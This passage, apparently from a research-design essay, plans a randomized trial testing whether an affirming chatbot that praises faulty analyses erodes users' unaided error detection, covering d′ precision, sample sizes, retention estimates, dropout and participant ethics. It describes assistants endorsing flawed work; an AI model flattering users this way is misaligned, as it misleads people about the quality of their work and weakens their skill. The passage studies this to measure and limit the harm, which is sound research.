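The main result would be the change in unassisted d′ from the first test to week 24 in the affirming group, minus the same change in the neutral group. Researchers would pool the flat-fee and bonus halves for this comparison. They should commit to it in advance, because with four groups and several tests they could make dozens of comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance.

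Suppose both groups start at 1.37, and the neutral group rises to 1.51 while the affirming group rises to 1.40. The difference between their gains is 0.03 − 0.14, or −0.11, even though neither group got worse. Affirmation would have held back learning, but the trial would show deskilling only if the affirming group fell below its own starting score and stayed there.

Practice raises scores, which can make a decline in error detection hard to see. In Wu's experiment, people who never asked for AI help went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute in about an hour, an improvement that could hide a substantial loss. Having everyone complete a practice set before the first real test would reduce this practice effect. Trattner also suggests randomly excusing some participants from an intermediate test, which would show how much the testing itself changes later scores.

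The possible explanations predict different results for the affirming group, compared with the neutral one.

| Effect of affirmation | Assistant running | Alone, flat fee | Alone, bonus | After the washout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference only | Lower d′ | Same | Same | Same |
| Reduced effort | Lower d′ | Lower d′ | About the same | Probably recovers |
| Reluctance to object | Fewer hits and false alarms | Fewer hits and false alarms | Smaller shift | Probably recovers |
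| Lost skill | Lower d′ | Lower d′ | Lower d′ | Still lower without practice |
| No effect | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Real results would probably be harder to interpret, because several of these effects could occur together. Recovery during the washout would also be ambiguous, since eight weeks of working alone would give people practice as well as time away from the assistant. Researchers could have a random half of each group do no study tasks during the washout. If that half recovered too, practice would be a less likely explanation.

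An analyst who has come to believe from the assistant that dropping cancelled customers is sound practice would also show lower d′ in every column, but mainly for that type of fault. After the final test, researchers could explain each fault type once and give analysts a few more reports to see whether a single correction is enough to restore detection.

### How precise one person's score is

A single person's d′ is quite uncertain, even after a long test. The standard approximation is

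SE² = H(1 − H) / [N₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N₂ φ(z(F))²]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound reports, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. With 100 reports of each kind, 70% hits and 20% false alarms, the two terms are about 0.017 and 0.020. The standard error is therefore about 0.19, for a d′ of 1.37.

The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.27, so one person's score would have to change by more than 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The drop from 1.68 to 1.09 for the reviewer in the earlier example would be just large enough. The trial could detect much smaller changes in a group's average, but it could rarely show that a particular analyst had got worse.

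The balance of faulty and sound reports also affects precision. Gan and Gan's example has 50% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 reports of each kind. Increasing the sound reports to 400 reduces it to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating their rate.

### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

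n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations of people's scores. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a difference of 0.2, it gives 393 people per group.

Adjusting for participants' first scores reduces the number needed per group because it removes much of the variation that existed before the trial. If first and later scores correlate at 0.7, the number falls from 393 to about 200 (393 × (1 − 0.7²)). Comparing changes in score instead would require about 236. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit 250 per group to finish with 200.

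Reviewing 200 reports four times is a lot to ask of participants, but shorter tests would require more people, as the next table shows. The table assumes that people's true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and that their true d′ at the start correlates at 0.8 with their true d′ later. The trial must detect a difference of 0.11 in d′, which is equivalent to catching 66% of faults instead of 70% with the same false-alarm rate.

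| Reports per test | Standard error of one person's d′ | Finishing, per group | Recruited, per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 faulty, 100 sound | 0.19 | 200 | 250 |
| 50 faulty, 50 sound | 0.27 | 280 | 350 |
| 20 faulty, 20 sound | 0.43 | 470 | 590 |

The middle option seems a reasonable compromise. It would require about 1,400 people in all, the same number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. If each session takes half an hour and each report two minutes, the sessions and main tests would take about 37 hours per person. At $12 an hour, the median rate in Ibrahim's studies, paying participants would cost more than $600,000, not counting bonuses or the other tests. Professional analysts would cost much more.

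Trattner warns that more participants can't make up for too few test items. If the 50 faulty reports contain only three types of fault, even a precise result might not apply to a fourth. Drawing each participant's reports from a larger pool would help.

### Estimating how much skill people retain

The main comparison shows whether the groups end up different, but not how quickly people lose skill. Gan and Gan estimate that by relating each test score to the one before it. If y is skill as their model measures it (unaided d′² above the untrained level), q is the share that survives each period, and u is what practice and training add, then

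next y = q × y + u

Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 1.68 stops practising, and untrained people have a d′² of 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's example. The reviewer's d′² is 2.83, so y is 2.83 − 0.25, or 2.58. If 85% of y remains, it falls to about 2.20, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.56. With the same false alarms, the reviewer catches 76% of faults instead of 80%.

Researchers would estimate q by regressing each person's score on their previous score and their recorded practice and training. If the tests are several periods apart, the regression estimates the share retained over the whole interval. For example, someone who loses 15% a month retains 61% after three months.

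Noise in the scores makes retention look worse than it is. Someone who was lucky on the first test will usually score lower on the next, even with no loss of skill. Under the assumptions in the table, a true retention rate of 0.85 between tests would appear as about 0.74 with 100 reports of each kind and 0.65 with 50.

To correct for this, Gan and Gan split each test into two halves and score them separately. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so whatever the halves have in common is real skill. Researchers then use one half's score as an instrument for the other's, which amounts to dividing the covariance between one half and the next test by the covariance between the two halves. If real differences in skill have a variance of 1.9, the first covariance is 0.85 × 1.9 and the second is 1.9, so the ratio is 0.85 again.

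Even with the split, some people may keep their scores high by practising in ways that nobody records, such as checking a friend's business plan. Their skill would seem to last without practice, so the estimate of q would be too high.

An affirming assistant might weaken error detection without changing q. If it does so by removing correction, people would forget at the usual rate but learn less from each analysis they write. The regression should therefore also estimate how much an hour of practice improves error detection in each group. A lower estimate for the affirming group would be evidence that its members were missing out on correction.

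### Introducing the assistant team by team

In a workplace, colleagues talk and share tools, so it may be impractical to give people on the same team different assistants. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checking tool to whole teams in a random order, known as a stepped-wedge design. With 12 teams, a new group of three might start using the tool every eight weeks, and everyone would take an unassisted test at each step. A drop in scores caused by a busy season would also appear in teams that had not yet started. The analysis must still adjust for the date, because more teams have the tool at later dates.

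Gan and Gan's design compares having a tool with not having one. To study affirmation, an organisation whose staff already use a fairly agreeable assistant could switch teams to a neutral one in random order. Every team would end up with the assistant that researchers expect to be better. But this would test whether people improve when affirmation stops, and if they didn't, affirmation could still have harmed them.

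People on the same team tend to have similar scores, so each additional team member adds less information. If 5% of the variation in scores is between teams of ten, a trial that assigned whole teams to one assistant would need 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, times as many people as one that assigned people individually. A stepped-wedge trial needs its own calculation, because each team also serves as its own comparison. In Gan and Gan's example, d′² falls by 0.37 in a single period. They note that one person's test, with a standard error of about 0.8, can't reveal a loss that small. But if everyone lost skill at the same rate, the change between two tests, averaged over 100 people, would have a standard error of about 0.11.

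They also propose randomly giving some staff extra training, to see whether it prevents a decline. A trial of an affirming assistant could similarly have an expert correct a few drafts each month for a random half of each group. If affirmation does harm by removing correction, the expert's corrections should shrink the gap between the affirming and neutral groups.

### Questionnaires and records of checking

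*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews several questionnaires about how people check and rely on AI. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale has 13 items on verification, motivation and reflection. People who scored higher on it verified information in more ways and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-powered chatbot. Another scale, which people complete after solving a problem with AI, distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance. Scores on S-TIAS, a three-item trust scale, predict whether people intend to rely on a system.

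These would be useful secondary measures, but none can replace the unassisted test. Verí combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a knowledge test and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from the same research programme, and AI literacy is not error detection, so the figure may not apply here. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that people who say they check carefully will catch more errors.

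Records of what people do are more direct. The software could log whether participants reopened the data file, recalculated a total or changed their draft after the assistant replied. It should also record what people asked for, because a simple count of messages wouldn't distinguish between different uses. Ru points out that two people can each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate the main argument.

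### Outside chatbots and dropout

Some participants, including those in the group without AI, will use other chatbots during the trial. Since ordinary chatbots tend to be mildly affirming, this would make the groups more alike. If outside use shrank the difference between the groups by a quarter, the trial would need about 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

With participants' permission, a browser extension could record visits to other AI tools, though it would miss use on a phone. Wu and colleagues excluded eight of their 150 participants because their reported AI use didn't match the logs. A long trial should keep such people in the main analysis. The assistant they were assigned could affect how much outside help they seek, so excluding them could make the groups differ in ways other than the assigned assistant.

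Selective dropout could be a bigger problem. If the weakest tenth of the neutral group left because they wanted more encouragement, and nobody left the affirming group, the neutral group's average would rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. That rise is as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect, and it would make affirmation look harmful even if it had no effect.

A dropout rate of one in five may be optimistic. In Rani's study, 28 of 105 people dropped out within four weeks. If 40% left this trial, researchers would need to recruit about 470 people per group to finish with 280. They should invite everyone to take the later tests for full pay, including those who stopped attending sessions. They should also report how bad the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

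### Showing that there is little or no harm

If the groups do not differ significantly, the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. To conclude that affirmation has no important effect, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference in either direction would matter. Trattner recommends an equivalence test, which in its usual form requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within those limits.

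If 280 people finished in each group, the 90% interval would extend about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. With limits of 0.11 in either direction, an estimate of −0.02 would support the conclusion that any effect is small. An estimate of −0.06 would be inconclusive, because its interval would reach about −0.12, beyond the limit, but the difference would not be statistically significant. If affirmation had no effect, the trial would have about a 75% chance of showing equivalence. Raising that to 80% would take about 9% more people.

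Trattner describes a study of health claims in which 474 people returned for a test about eight days later. Even with that many participants, the comparison between two versions of the assistant was inconclusive, with limits of five percentage points.

Even if the affirming and neutral groups detect errors equally well, both might have declined compared with people working without AI, so the result would not show that assistants are harmless in general. Researchers should also report how both groups compare with people working without AI, although this would not isolate the effect of affirmation.

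### Assigning people to a misleading assistant

The affirming assistant would tell participants that faulty work is good, and researchers would expect some of them to believe it. Misleading participants this way is easier to justify because ordinary chatbots already do it to some extent. Researchers could keep the assistant no more affirming than popular chatbots, which would also make the results more relevant but might make any effect harder to detect.

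Participants in Ibrahim's trial gave informed consent but didn't know which assistant they had. A study of error detection could tell everyone that the assistants differ in how critical they are and that any of them may overlook mistakes. The warning might make people more careful and so reduce the effect, but it would do so in every group. Hiding the risk altogether would be hard to defend in a six-month trial.

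The analyses should be fictional, so that nobody acts on a bad one at work. Trattner similarly recommends that researchers use simulations, rather than real high-stakes decisions, to study what happens when help is taken away. In the team-by-team version the work is real, so an independent colleague should continue to review anything important.

An independent committee could examine the 12-week results and stop the affirming group if its scores had fallen by more than an agreed amount. At the end, researchers should give every participant the correct answers, an explanation of every fault their assistant endorsed, and practice at finding such faults. Trattner adds that researchers should not delay a necessary correction to protect the final measurement. If a participant appeared to be using a faulty method at work, the researchers would have to tell them, even if that made the person's later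 scores less useful.
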